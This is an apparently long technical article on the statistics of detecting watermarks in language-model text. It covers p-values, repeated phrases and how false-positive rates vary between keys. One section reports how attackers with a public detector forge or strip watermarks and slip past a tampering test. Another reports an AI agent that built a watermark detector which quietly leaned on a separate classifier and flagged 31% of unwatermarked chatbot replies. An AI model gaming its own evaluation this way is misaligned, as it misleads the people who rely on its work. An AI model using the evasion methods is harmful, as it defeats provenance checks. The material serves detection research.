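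With only six assignments, the p-value can't be below 1/6. A long text with four-token contexts allows far more assignments, and the detector could also use tables from contexts that don't occur in the text. But swapping tables requires the hash to produce unrelated numbers for different contexts under the same key. The key-resampling test doesn't require this, and a detector with context-hashed keys can change the key as easily as the context, so there is little reason to prefer swapping tables.

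### Scrambling the words

One method is to shuffle the words, hash the new contexts with the real key and score the scrambled text. This needs only the existing detector and a few lines of code, but it assumes that the words are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. That assumption is unreasonable for prose, where people repeat phrases on purpose and out of habit.

One scrambled version of the example is "saw the the dog run dog", which has five different pairs and a score variance of 5. The six words have 180 distinguishable orders, and only 24 contain a repeated pair. The real text, which has a variance of 7, is therefore compared mostly with texts that have a variance of 5. The comparison scores vary too little, so the p-value tends to be too small when the real score is high.

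The error can be worked out exactly for "tick tock tick tock tick tock" under red-green lists with half the vocabulary green. The two words form four possible pairs, each green or red with equal probability, so there are 16 equally likely colourings (treating the pairs as independent, which is nearly true for a large vocabulary). If "tick tock" is the only green pair, the real text has three green tokens, none of the other 19 orders has as many, and the p-value is 1/20. If "tock tick" is also green, the real text has five green tokens, only the alternating order starting with "tock" has as many, and the p-value is 2/20.

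Of the 16 colourings, one gives a p-value of at most 5%, two give at most 10% and four give at most 20%. The false-positive rates at these cutoffs are 6.25%, 12.5% and 25%, each 1.25 times the cutoff. The error is much larger in a longer text. If "tick tock" occurs 200 times in a row, five of the 16 colourings give p-values close to zero, so a detector with a 1% cutoff would flag the text under about 31% of keys.

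If every word in the text is different, the scrambling test is exact on average over keys. Every order then has the same number of distinct pairs, and a randomly drawn key does not tend to favour the real order. Hardly any English passage of useful length meets this condition, because common words such as "the" repeat.

### Scrambling the scores

A detector could shuffle the finished token scores instead of the text or key. Suppose six tokens score 0.3, 0.6, 2.8, 2.1, 2.5 and 0.2. Their sum is 8.5 in any order, so every shuffle ties with the real text and the p-value is 1, even if the text is heavily watermarked. Shuffling whole tables avoids this problem because it brings in numbers for words that the writer or model didn't choose at that position.

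Shuffled scores can still test a statistic that depends on order, such as the highest total of three neighbouring scores. Here that total is 2.8 + 2.1 + 2.5 = 7.4. A shuffle reaches 7.4 only if it puts the three highest scores side by side, which happens in 4 of the 20 ways to place them, so the p-value is 0.2. The null hypothesis is now that no part of the text scores differently from the rest. An evenly watermarked text fits this hypothesis about as well as human text does, so the test concerns where a watermark is and can't establish whether there is one.

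The scores also have to be exchangeable, and they aren't when pairs repeat. If someone writes "no no no no no", a context-hashed detector gives the same score at each repetition. If that score is high, the run of high scores looks just like a watermarked passage.

### Finding the watermarked passages

The location of high scores matters when someone has mixed their own writing with a model's. Li and colleagues (2024) look for change points, where a series starts to follow a different distribution. Their detector centres a window of about 20 tokens on each token in turn and computes a p-value for each window by comparing the real position key with fresh ones, searching for the best alignment for each key. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unwatermarked stretches and cluster near zero in watermarked ones.

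For a text of $m$ tokens, the detector considers every possible split point $\tau$ and computes

$$S(\tau) = \sup_{t \in [0,1]} \frac{\tau(m-\tau)}{m^{3/2}}\,\bigl|F_{1:\tau}(t) - F_{\tau+1:m}(t)\bigr|,$$

where $F_{1:\tau}(t)$ is the share of p-values at or below $t$ before the split and $F_{\tau+1:m}(t)$ is the share after it. The leading factor is small near the ends of the text, where one side of the split would contain only a few p-values. The detector picks the $\tau$ with the highest $S(\tau)$.

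Every series has a highest value, so the detector has to test whether that value is higher than chance would produce. Li and colleagues reject shuffling the p-values for this test because neighbouring windows overlap. In a six-token text with three-token windows, the first and second windows share two tokens, while the first and fourth share none. The p-values are therefore not exchangeable. Even in unwatermarked text, low p-values cluster together, and shuffling would break up these clusters and make ordinary drift look like a real change.

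Instead, the researchers use a moving block bootstrap. It randomly chooses blocks of 20 consecutive p-values, allowing repeats, and joins 25 of them into a new series of 500. This preserves the dependence within each block and loses it only at the joins. The detector repeats this many times and ranks the real maximum among the resampled maxima. This second p-value is approximate, unlike the p-values for single windows.

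To find several changes, the detector runs the procedure on overlapping intervals of different lengths. It accepts the change found in the shortest significant interval, discards every other interval that contains that point, and continues with the rest. For a single change, Li and colleagues prove that the error in its location is of order $\sqrt{mB\log(m/B)}/D$, where $m$ is the length of the text, $B$ is the window length, and $D$ measures how far the watermarked p-values are from uniform. The result leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the size of the error in tokens for a particular estimate. It implies that when a text becomes four times as long, the error in tokens slightly more than doubles.

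The 2024 experiments used 500-token texts from GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, with 100 prompts per setting and up to four changes per text. Gumbel-max gave more accurate boundaries than inverse transform sampling throughout. The researchers counted false detections in text that was watermarked from beginning to end. In one such text, the two inverse transform detectors reported a change at tokens 157 and 158 because they missed the watermark in some windows. That experiment measures how often the method splits up a watermarked text, but not how often it would wrongly find a watermarked passage in someone's own essay.

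In the adaptive version that Li and colleagues published in 2025, the weighted statistic described earlier replaces the plain sum. The text before each window can stand in for the missing prompt, and an empty prompt worked about as well as an estimated one. Inverse transform sampling needed a different statistic. An unedited watermarked token always has its number $u_i$ inside the stretch of the line assigned to that token, so a standard likelihood ratio drops to zero as soon as a single edited token falls outside. The researchers allow for a share $\varepsilon$ of unrelated tokens and maximise

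$$\sum_i \log\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{p_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{u_i \in I_i\} + \varepsilon\right)$$

over $\varepsilon$, where $I_i$ is that stretch, $p_i$ is its length and the indicator is 1 if $u_i$ lies inside it. A stray token then lowers the score without wiping it out.

Short windows contain too little evidence, while long ones blur the boundary between segments. For example, if the watermark starts at token 101, a 50-token window centred on token 76 already includes its first token. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Rand index, the share of token pairs that the estimated and true segmentations both put together or both keep apart. It was 0.88 with 10-token windows, 0.94 with 20, 0.96 with 30 and 0.92 with 50. They used 20 tokens in their main experiments, even though 30 scored higher, following a rule of thumb based on text length.

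This resampling is slow because each of 500 windows needs 99 fresh keys and a search for the best alignment under each one. Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, avoid it by working directly with token scores. They also object to treating the two ends of a watermarked passage as separate changes, since the scores rise at one end and return to the same baseline at the other. Their algorithm, WISER, adds up the scores in blocks and keeps the blocks whose totals would be unlikely in unwatermarked text. It drops short isolated groups, then adjusts the ends of each remaining passage so that the tokens left outside look as unwatermarked as possible. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the passages are long enough and far enough apart, the error in locating their ends stays bounded however long the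 text becomes.

WISER's speed depends on a stronger assumption. Bonnerjee and colleagues assume that every position has its own independent random value, which makes the scores of unwatermarked tokens independent and identically distributed. Position keys satisfy this, but context-hashed keys don't when contexts recur, so a repeated slogan could push a block over the threshold. Li and colleagues' window p-values avoid this problem because the slogan repeats under the fresh keys too. Their slower method seems the better choice for an accusation that rests on one paragraph of a longer essay, though its boundaries are still estimates.

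### Swapping a public and a private score

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, use a permutation test to check whether someone has tampered with a watermark. They start from TextSeal, a form of Gumbel-max that picks one of two keys at random for each token. They propose that a provider release a detector for one key and keep the other private. An attacker could use the public detector to choose edits that remove the watermark or forge one in human text, but those edits would change the public score more than the private one.

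At each position $t$, the provider's test takes the difference $d_t$ between the public and private token scores, and it adds these up to get $T$. Forgery makes $T$ positive and removal makes it negative. Without tampering, either key was equally likely to be the one in use at any position, so swapping the labels "public" and "private" there changes nothing about the distribution. A swap reverses the sign of $d_t$. The test therefore flips the signs at random $R$ times and, for forgery, computes

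$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T^{(r)} \ge T\}}{R + 1},$$

where $T^{(r)}$ is the total after the $r$-th set of flips. Suppose five tokens have differences of 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only the real one reaches the total of 4.9, so an exhaustive test gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03.

The test swaps labels only within a position, so "dog" and "saw" don't need to have similar scores. It requires that each position's labels can be swapped separately. A repeated pair gets the same two scores each time, so its differences always have the same sign, and flipping only one of them creates a pattern that no two keys could produce. Scoring a position only if its context is new under both keys avoids this, and Milis and colleagues do so in their experiments with contexts of unequal length. The test also requires the watermark to use both keys equally often. If TextSeal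 used the public key 60% of the time, watermarked text would tend to have a positive $T$ without any tampering.

The tampering test runs after an ordinary watermark test on the combined score. It tests for forgery if the first test detects a watermark, and for removal otherwise. Choosing the direction from the data would normally distort the p-value, but swapping labels doesn't change the sum of the two scores, so the first test gives the same result for every sign pattern. The same invariance makes shuffled scores useless for detecting a watermark. If the first test had used only the public score, the texts in which it detected a watermark would already have unusually high values of $T$, and the second test would report too many forgeries.

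Milis and colleagues use 50,000 random sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. This takes about 277 milliseconds per text, compared with 44 for the watermark test. They checked the tampering test on 10,000 unwatermarked and 10,000 watermarked texts generated by Qwen2.5-7B, and the false-positive rates closely followed the cutoffs. On 5,992 unaltered watermarked texts, the test wrongly reported forgery in 5.31% at a 5% cutoff, 1.05% at 1% and 0.17% at 0.1%. The 0.17% is about ten texts, compared with an expected six, and chance could easily explain the difference.

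An unwatermarked text can fail either stage, so the overall false-positive rate is nearly double the cutoff. With a 1% cutoff at each stage, the expected rate is 1.99%, and the pipeline flagged 1.5% of 799 unwatermarked texts. At 5%, the expected rate is 9.75%, and it flagged 8.5%. Milis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a slightly conservative watermark test. These 799 texts also came from a model. The researchers checked the calibration of the watermark tests, but not the tampering test, on human answers to Reddit questions. For human writing, the tampering test's false-positive rate therefore rests on the symmetry argument, which is sound if the provider draws both keys at random and the writer knows neither.

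A simpler test counts the positive differences and compares that number with what coin tosses would give. At a 0.1% cutoff, it caught more removals by paraphrase than the sign-flip test (87% against 82% in one attack), because paraphrasing shifts nearly every position. The sign-flip test also uses the size of each difference, and it caught 9.5% of forgeries made by editing individual words, compared with 3.2% for the simpler test. Neither test can detect an ordinary paraphrase made without the public detector, since that weakens both scores equally. An attacker who knows about the test can also avoid detection by limiting their edits. When forgers could see every token's public score and replace up to 20% of the words, 19% of forgeries got past both stages. This rose to 45% when they stopped editing soon after the public detector reported a watermark.

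## Repeated phrases and the assumption of independent scores

The key-resampling test has to score a text a thousand times to report a p-value of 0.001. Many detectors instead score the text once and look the result up in a theoretical distribution, which is much faster and can give far smaller p-values. But the usual formulas assume that token scores are independent, which is false for text with repeated phrases.

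### The normal, binomial and gamma formulas

The z-test of Kirchenbauer and colleagues models the number of green tokens among $T$ tokens with a normal curve, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. The p-value is the area under the curve above the observed $z$.

The approximation is poor far from the mean, which is where an accusation needs it. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, replaced it with exact distributions. For red-green lists, the p-value of a text with $s$ green tokens is the binomial probability of $s$ or more:

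$$p = \sum_{k=s}^{T}\binom{T}{k}\gamma^k(1-\gamma)^{T-k}.$$

For Gumbel-max, the gamma distribution gives a text with a total score of $S$ the p-value

$$p = \frac{1}{\Gamma(T)}\int_S^\infty x^{T-1}e^{-x}\,dx.$$

The choice of formula matters more as the score rises. A 200-token text with a Gumbel-max score of 236 has a p-value of about 0.005 under the normal curve and 0.008 under the gamma distribution. At a score of 270, the p-value is about 4 in 10 million under the normal curve and about 4 in a million under the gamma distribution, so the normal curve's p-value is roughly ten times too small.

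Both exact formulas still assume that scores are independent, and repeated phrases violate this assumption. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrated the problem with the name "Barack Obama". If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article that uses the name often enough may look watermarked.

### One pair, forty times

Suppose a detector scores 200 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green. One repeated pair occurs 40 times, and the other 160 pairs are all different. The formula gives a mean of 50 green tokens and a standard deviation of

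$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1.$$

But the 40 occurrences amount to a single random draw that counts 40 times. Multiplying a random number by 40 multiplies its variance by $40^2$, so the true standard deviation over keys is

$$\sqrt{(160 + 40^2) \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 18.2.$$

The pair is green under a quarter of all keys. Under those keys, the text has 80 green tokens on average, 40 from the pair and 40 from the rest. That gives $z \approx 4.9$ and a normal p-value of about 5 in 10 million. Under the other keys, the text has 40 green tokens on average and $z$ is about −1.6. The formula gives the right mean over all keys but far too small a spread. With a cutoff of $z = 4$, the detector would flag this text under about a fifth of all keys, compared with the 3 in 100,000 implied by the normal curve.

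Switching to the exact binomial formula barely helps, because 80 green tokens out of 200 still gives a p-value of about 2 in a million. The key-resampling test gives about 0.13, because a quarter of the fresh keys also make the repeated pair green, and roughly half of those keys give at least 80 green tokens.

In general, if the different pairs in a text occur $n_1, n_2, \dots$ times, repetition multiplies the formula's variance by

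$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_j n_j^2.$$

This factor is 8.8 in the example. Milder repetition raises the false-positive rate less, but the increase is proportionally larger at stricter cutoffs. If 20 of the pairs in a 200-token text occur twice and the rest once, the factor is 1.2. A detector with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% then has a true rate of about 6.7%, a difference few users would notice. At $z = 4$, the true rate is about 13 in 100,000, four times the nominal rate.

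### A million tests on Wikipedia

Early checks of the formulas used too few texts to reveal this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 texts per setting and found at most one false positive in any run. At a predicted rate of 3 in 100,000, 500 texts should produce 0.015 false positives on average, so a detector's actual rate could be many times higher without the test showing it.

Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia in many languages, cut them to 256 tokens and tested each under ten keys. This gave a million results for each scheme and context length. The z-test produced far more false positives than expected in theory. Longer contexts reduced the excess, but the researchers concluded that a reliable z-test would need contexts much longer than eight tokens.

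One ordinary article had a p-value of about $10^{-21}$. It was a short entry on *Nesothrips*, a genus of small insects, and its list formatting repeated the same few tokens. If the formula were right, the smallest of a million p-values would be around $10^{-6}$.

The exact formulas brought the false-positive rates closer to theory, but the rates remained too high until the detector also stopped counting repeats. Fernandez and colleagues tried two rules for this. The first scores a token only if its context is new, and the second scores it only if that context and token have not yet occurred together. In "the dog saw the dog run", with a one-token context, both rules skip the second "dog". The first rule also skips "run", because the context "dog" has occurred before, while the second rule scores it. They preferred the second rule because it keeps more evidence.

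With exact formulas and each pair scored once, the measured false-positive rates matched the theory for every context length except zero, where they were still slightly too high. With no context, the same keyed numbers apply at every position in every text. Common words therefore get the same scores in all 100,000 texts, and ten keys provide only ten independent draws for a word like "the". This may explain the remaining gap.

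Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested scoring each pair only once, but had not tested it. A repeat then counts as neither green nor red, and $T$ does not increase. In the 40-fold example, this leaves 161 scores. If the repeated pair is green, the text has 41 green tokens on average, compared with a mean of 40.25 over all keys, so the pair hardly affects the result.

Their other suggestion was a longer context, since long phrases repeat less often than short ones. A longer context makes the watermark more fragile. In one of Fernandez and colleagues' Gumbel-max settings, a detector with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 caught 66% of watermarked texts with a one-token context and 71% with a four-token context. After about 30% of the tokens were randomly replaced, it caught 20% with the one-token context and 6% with the four-token context.

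A longer context also leaves some repeats in place. Cai and colleagues give examples from literature, including Gatsby's "Why of course you can! Why of course you can!" Each exclamation is six tokens long, so the second repeats five pairs with a one-token context and two with a four-token context.

### Which scores remain related

To work out exactly which scores depend on each other, Cai and colleagues first group positions in a text with the same context into blocks, then split each block by token. In "the dog saw the dog run", for example, the block for the context "dog" contains "saw" and "run". They call the smallest groups that are independent of each other "minimal units".

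The minimal unit depends on the watermark. In Gumbel-max, the key supplies a separate random number for every word, so "saw" and "run" have independent scores even though they share a context. The minimal units are therefore the four different pairs. If the detector scores each pair only once, the scores are independent and the gamma formula is exact for every text, provided the key is random and the hash function behaves like a random one. The formula then gives the p-value that a key-resampling test on the same scores would approach as the number of fresh keys grows.

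Cai and colleagues also asked whether discarding repeats wastes evidence. The detector doesn't know the model's probabilities, so they looked for the scoring rule that performs best in the worst case, assuming only that no token's probability exceeds $1 - \Delta$. When $\Delta$ is small, meaning that the model may be almost certain of its choice, the best score for a pair that occurs $k \ge 2$ times is

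$$\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{1-\Delta}\,\log U,$$

where $U$ is the pair's keyed number and $k$ is smaller than the vocabulary. The pair enters the total once, however often it occurs. The number of occurrences affects only the weight $k/(k-1)$, which falls from 2 for a pair that occurs twice towards 1 for a pair that occurs many times. When $\Delta$ is large, the best score is

$$\log\left(U^{\Delta/(1-\Delta)} + U^{(1-\Delta)/\Delta}\right),$$

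which doesn't depend on $k$ at all. For values of $\Delta$ in between, the best rule has no simple formula. Scoring each pair once is therefore close to the best possible rule for Gumbel-max.

Inverse transform sampling is harder because all the tokens in a block share the number $u$. In the context-hashed version that Cai and colleagues analyse, each context has its own random vocabulary ordering and its own $u$. Suppose the rescaled rank of one token after "the" is 0.9 away from $u$. Then $u$ must lie within 0.1 of one end of the scale, which raises the expected distance of any other token after "the" from 0.33 to about 0.45. Scores within a block are therefore dependent even when the tokens differ, so the minimal unit is the whole block.

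For a large vocabulary, the correlation between two such scores is exactly 0.1. Its effect on the variance of the total grows with the number of words that follow the same context. If 21 different words follow "the", as they easily might on a page of English, the sum of their scores has three times the variance it would have if the scores were independent. Dropping duplicates doesn't fix this, because the 21 pairs of context and word are all different.

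Cai and colleagues score each block as a whole. They calculate how likely its combination of distances is with a watermark and without one, and use the logarithm of the ratio as the score. To set the cutoff, the detector can simulate new keyed numbers for every block while keeping the text's pattern of repetition. This is in effect a key-resampling test with a random number generator in place of the hash function. In their experiments, the new rules controlled the false-positive rate and detected watermarks about as well as existing methods, sometimes better.

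### A single green list for every position

Repetition matters most when the watermark ignores context. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposed a red-green scheme that uses the same green list at every position. Replacing a token changes only that token's score, so the scheme is about twice as robust to edits as one with a one-token context. But every word that occurs twice is a repeated pair, and every English text of useful length contains many such words.

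Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on false positives that takes this into account. Let $n_i$ be the number of times word $i$ occurs in a text of $n$ tokens, and define

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i^2, \qquad C = \max_i n_i.$$

For any text chosen without knowledge of the list, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the random choice of list,

$$z \le \sqrt{\frac{64\,V\log(9/\alpha)}{1-\gamma}} + \frac{16\,C\log(9/\alpha)}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

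$V$ is the same variance factor as in the 40-fold example, but for single words instead of pairs. If all the words are different, $V$ and $C$ are both 1. If the text is one word repeated $n$ times, both equal $n$, and no useful limit exists.

The detector can compute $V$ and $C$ from the text, so it could in principle set a stricter cutoff for more repetitive writing, but the constants in the bound are too large for this to be practical. For 200 different tokens, with half the vocabulary green and a false-positive rate of 1%, the cutoff would be $z \approx 45$. The highest $z$ that 200 tokens can reach is about 14, so the detector would never flag such a text. The theorem shows how word diversity affects the risk of a false positive, but a detector needs another way to set its cutoff. Zhao and colleagues suggest $z = 6$ as a default, based on the gap they saw between the scores of watermarked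 and unwatermarked texts.

The theorem, like the guarantee for the key-resampling test, concerns a randomly drawn list, so it doesn't limit the share of human texts that one particular list would flag.

Their alternative detector, Unique, counts each different word once, which sets $V$ and $C$ to 1 for every text. A slight dependence remains, because the green list contains a fixed number of tokens. If one word is green, there is one place fewer for the others. For $m$ different words and a vocabulary of $N$, this multiplies the variance by

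$$1 - \frac{m-1}{N-1}.$$

With 150 different words and a vocabulary of 50,000, the factor is 0.997, which lowers the 1% cutoff from 2.33 to 2.32. Ignoring the correction makes the test very slightly conservative.

Zhao and colleagues checked the corrected cutoff on 6,200 unwatermarked texts of varied length, including web pages, human answers to questions on Reddit and English-language exam essays. They used several green lists, and the false-positive rates were close to the intended ones. The sample is large enough to check a 1% rate, which would produce about 62 false positives, but too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000.

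### Two checks from 2026

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test of the formulas, measuring false positives on one million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. TextSeal is the two-key form of Gumbel-max, and its detector scores each pair once before calculating a p-value. In the unweighted version, the false-positive rate closely matched the formula for cutoffs down to about 1 in 10,000.

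They also tested a version that gives more weight to tokens a small language model finds hard to predict, since these carry more of the watermark. A weighted sum of exponential scores doesn't follow a gamma distribution exactly, so Sander and colleagues use the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. For weights $w_i$, its shape and scale are

$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\theta\sum w_i^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \theta\,\frac{\sum w_i^2}{\sum w_i},$$

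where $\theta$ is the variance of one token's combined score under the two keys, 0.82 in their default setting. This version also kept its false-positive rate within the intended limits. The weights depend only on the text, so they are the same under every key and leave the scores independent.

A formula for a different kind of watermark did worse. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a watermark that hides a message, such as a user's identifier, in the text. The message is the slope and intercept of a straight line in a finite number system with $2^n$ elements. A hash of the key and the preceding token gives an $x$ value. The next $n$ tokens encode the $n$ bits of the matching $y$ value, with a green token for 1 and a red one for 0.

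The detector turns each block of $n$ tokens into a point, finds the line that passes through the most points and flags the text if that line has at least $\tau$ of them. In unwatermarked text, the points should be scattered at random. Two points define a line, and each further point lands on it with probability $2^{-n}$. If the $N$ points are independent and uniformly distributed, the false-positive rate is therefore at most

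$$\binom{N}{\tau}2^{-n(\tau-2)}.$$

Janas and colleagues tested this bound on 6,791 human-written answers from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They scored 208 tokens per answer and used one random key for each value of $n$. The table converts their rates into numbers of texts.

| Message length (bits) | Points needed on one line | Expected false positives, at most | False positives found |
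|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 26.6 | 35 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 31.4 | 32 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| 32 | 3 | 29.6 | 31 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.001 | 0 |

The measured rate exceeded the bound in seven of the eight rows, but chance could explain most of the differences individually. Chance easily explains finding 32 false positives instead of 31.4, and even 35 instead of 26.6 would happen about once in 15 tries. The single false positive in the sixth row is much harder to explain by chance, because under the bound the probability of seeing even one is about 1 in 1,600.

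Janas and colleagues attribute the excess to the uneven word frequencies of real text, which a single key cannot average out. Repetition is another plausible cause, because their detector keeps every copy of a repeated point. If a phrase recurs at the right spacing and produces the same point four times, those four copies form a line of five with almost any other point. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers recommend the bound for target rates of 1% and 0.1% but warn against relying on it at 0.01%, where the suggested cutoffs missed the target for three of the four message lengths.

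### What dropping repeats costs

Scoring each pair only once leaves the detector fewer tokens to score. In Fernandez and colleagues' experiments on generated text, the detector scored about 150 tokens per text with a context of one or four tokens and about 100 with no context. If every token carried the same amount of signal, going from 150 scores to 100 would lower the typical z-score of a watermarked text by about 18%.

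With a single green list, Zhao and colleagues' ordinary detector and Unique both caught every unedited watermarked text from LLaMA-13B at a false-positive rate of 1%. After ChatGPT had paraphrased the texts, the ordinary detector caught 78% on one dataset and 85% on the other, while Unique caught 68% and 77%. For the larger LLaMA-65B, the differences were about 5 and 1.5 percentage points, on a sample of only 100 sentences.

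With longer contexts, skipping repeats loses less signal and may even improve detection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a repeated phrase is usually predictable, so its tokens carry little watermark and mostly dilute the signal from the rest. Some generators also switch the watermark off when a context recurs, because identical keyed numbers can cause repetitive loops. Later tokens in that context then carry no signal, so the detector loses nothing by skipping them. In a preliminary test, Janas and colleagues found that removing duplicate points would raise their recovery rate for the hidden message by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

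The key-resampling test is valid with or without repeats, but it can benefit even more from dropping them. Suppose the text in the 40-fold example is watermarked and half of the 160 tokens outside the repeated pair are green, twice the normal share. If the pair is red, the text has 80 green tokens. About one fresh key in eight reaches that total because it makes the pair green, so the p-value is around 0.13 and the detector misses a strong watermark. If the detector counts the pair only once, the score is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and the p-value is the smallest the test can produce. Dropping repeats keeps the test valid because the rule for doing so depends only on the text.

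The detector has to identify repeats by the inputs to the hash function. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a more secure scheme in which a token's colour depends on the token itself and on one earlier token, which the key selects from the several before it. Two different five-token passages can then share the pair of tokens that determines their score. A detector that drops only identical passages would count that score twice and treat the two copies as independent.

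Even a correct rule removes repeats only within a single text. A stock phrase that occurs once in each of a thousand essays gets the same score in all of them as long as the provider keeps the same key.

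## One key used on many texts

The proof behind the key-resampling test gives an upper limit on how often a random key would wrongly flag a given text. But a school is concerned with how many essays the detector will wrongly flag, among those its students wrote themselves, under the one key in use.

### Three kinds of validity

Dao and colleagues distinguish three guarantees. Let $p_\xi(x)$ be the p-value of text $x$ under key $\xi$, and let $P$ be a population of unwatermarked texts, such as the essays that a school receives. Under one key, the false-positive rate at cutoff $\alpha$ is

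$$\mathrm{FPR}_P(\xi) = P_{X \sim P}\bigl(p_\xi(X) \le \alpha\bigr).$$

| Guarantee | Usual name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on average over keys | marginal validity | the average of $\mathrm{FPR}_P(\xi)$ over random keys is at most $\alpha$ |
| Valid for every text | pointwise validity | for each text $x$, a random key gives $p_\xi(x) \le \alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ |
| Valid for a fixed key | conditional validity | $\mathrm{FPR}_P(\xi) \le \alpha$ for every key the provider might draw, apart from a set of probability zero |

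Validity for every text implies validity on average over keys. If each text has at most a 1% chance of a false positive under a random key, so does a text picked at random, provided the text and the key are independent. Validity for every fixed key also implies validity on average, because if each key's false-positive rate is at most 1%, so is the average. Neither of these two guarantees implies the other, and validity on average implies neither. Dao and colleagues give a case in which 90% of keys never produce a false positive and the other 10% cause a tenth of human texts to be flagged. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but one provider in ten has a rate of 10%.

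*AutoMark* describes a deliberately naive detector that is valid for every text but not for a fixed key. The key splits the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Any given text has a 1% chance of being flagged when the key is chosen at random. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

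The opposite failure occurred in the same paper's early experiments, in which AI agents designed watermarks. One agent's detector ranked the real key among 1,023 others, but it also flagged any text that a separate classifier, which did not use the key, judged to be machine-written. The agent had set the cutoffs to keep false positives on human texts within 1%, but the detector wrongly flagged 31% of chatbot replies without a watermark. It would have flagged any text the classifier picked out, whatever the key, so it was not valid for every text, however well it did on human writing.

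A false-positive guarantee for a fixed key must also specify the population of texts it covers. If the population is a single text, the false-positive rate under one key is either 0 or 100%, so a detector that met a 1% limit under every key and for every possible population could never flag any text.

### One key and 500 pairs

Suppose a provider uses red-green lists with a quarter of the vocabulary green, and each passage it tests contains 500 distinct pairs of context and token. Over random keys, the number of green pairs averages 125, with a standard deviation of 9.7. At a 1% cutoff, the detector therefore flags passages with 148 or more green pairs. Suppose also that 100 of the 500 pairs, such as "of the" and "it is", occur in every passage, and the remaining 400 differ between passages.

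A fixed key gives the 100 shared pairs the same colours in every passage. If the key makes 25 of them green, the expected number, passages still average 125 green pairs, but only the other 400 pairs vary. The standard deviation therefore falls to 8.7, and the detector flags about 0.5% of passages. If the key makes 34 of them green, the average rises to 134 and the detector flags about 6%.

Roughly 3% of keys make at least 34 of the shared pairs green. Around 70% of keys give a false-positive rate below the intended 1%, while about a fifth give a rate above 1.5%. The average over all keys is still 1%, but most providers would have a lower rate and a minority would have a much higher one.

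The key-resampling test has the same problem. With many fresh keys, its p-value approaches the share of all keys that would make at least as many of the passage's pairs green. That share depends only on how many pairs are green, not on whether other passages contain them, so the cutoff is again about 147.5. The test is valid for every text because any given passage has a 1% chance of a false positive under a random key. But under the key with 34 shared green pairs, the test flags about 6% of passages.

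Topic and genre determine which pairs are shared. Essays on *Macbeth* repeat "Lady Macbeth", contracts repeat "subject to", and many program files open with the same licence. A key that works well on news may happen to make many of the common pairs in another genre green.

False positives then come in groups. If 30 essays each had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, two or more would be flagged about 4% of the time. With a key that has a 6% false positive rate, this happens more than half the time. A second flagged essay in the same class therefore doesn't confirm the first.

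### An exact test that still depends on the key

These differences between keys arise even when the formulas are correct and no text repeats itself. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) describes a watermark that uses no hash function or token scores and whose p-values are exact for every text. The key $\xi$ is a long list of independent Gaussian random numbers, which the provider adds to some of the model's weights before generating text.

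To test a text written in response to a prompt, the detector uses the original model, without the added numbers. It computes the gradient $g$ of the text's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that would raise that probability fastest. It then measures how closely the key points in that direction:

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, g\rangle}{\sigma\,\|g\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the key. If the text is independent of the key, the gradient is a fixed direction as far as the key is concerned. A list of independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance behaves the same way along every direction, so $\psi$ is exactly standard normal for any text, and the p-value is the area under the normal curve above $\psi$.

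Block and colleagues state that their error bounds are "marginalized over the key", meaning averaged over random keys. When Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 GaussMark keys, the average false-positive rate was between 0.97% and 1.00% on every set of texts, as the theory predicts for a 1% cutoff. But 17% of the keys had a false-positive rate above 1.5% on chat logs from an Ubuntu support channel.

### A thousand keys on eleven collections of text

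GaussMark was one of several schemes in that experiment. Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each scheme and measured each key's false-positive rate on up to 10,000 texts from each of 12 public corpora. They cut each text to its first 1,000 tokens and used formula p-values with a target false-positive rate of 1%. They called a key bad on a corpus if its false-positive rate there exceeded 1.5%. A key with a true rate of 1% has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1.5% through sampling error.

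The table shows the percentage of bad keys on the 11 corpora used to test the formula cutoffs. The first three schemes use a one-token context, the last two use a four-token context, and GaussMark uses no context.

| Text | Red-green lists | TextSeal | Gumbel-max | GaussMark | SynthID-Text, mean score | textGrain, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages (C4) | 9.6 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
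| Wikipedia | 9.4 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 11.6 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
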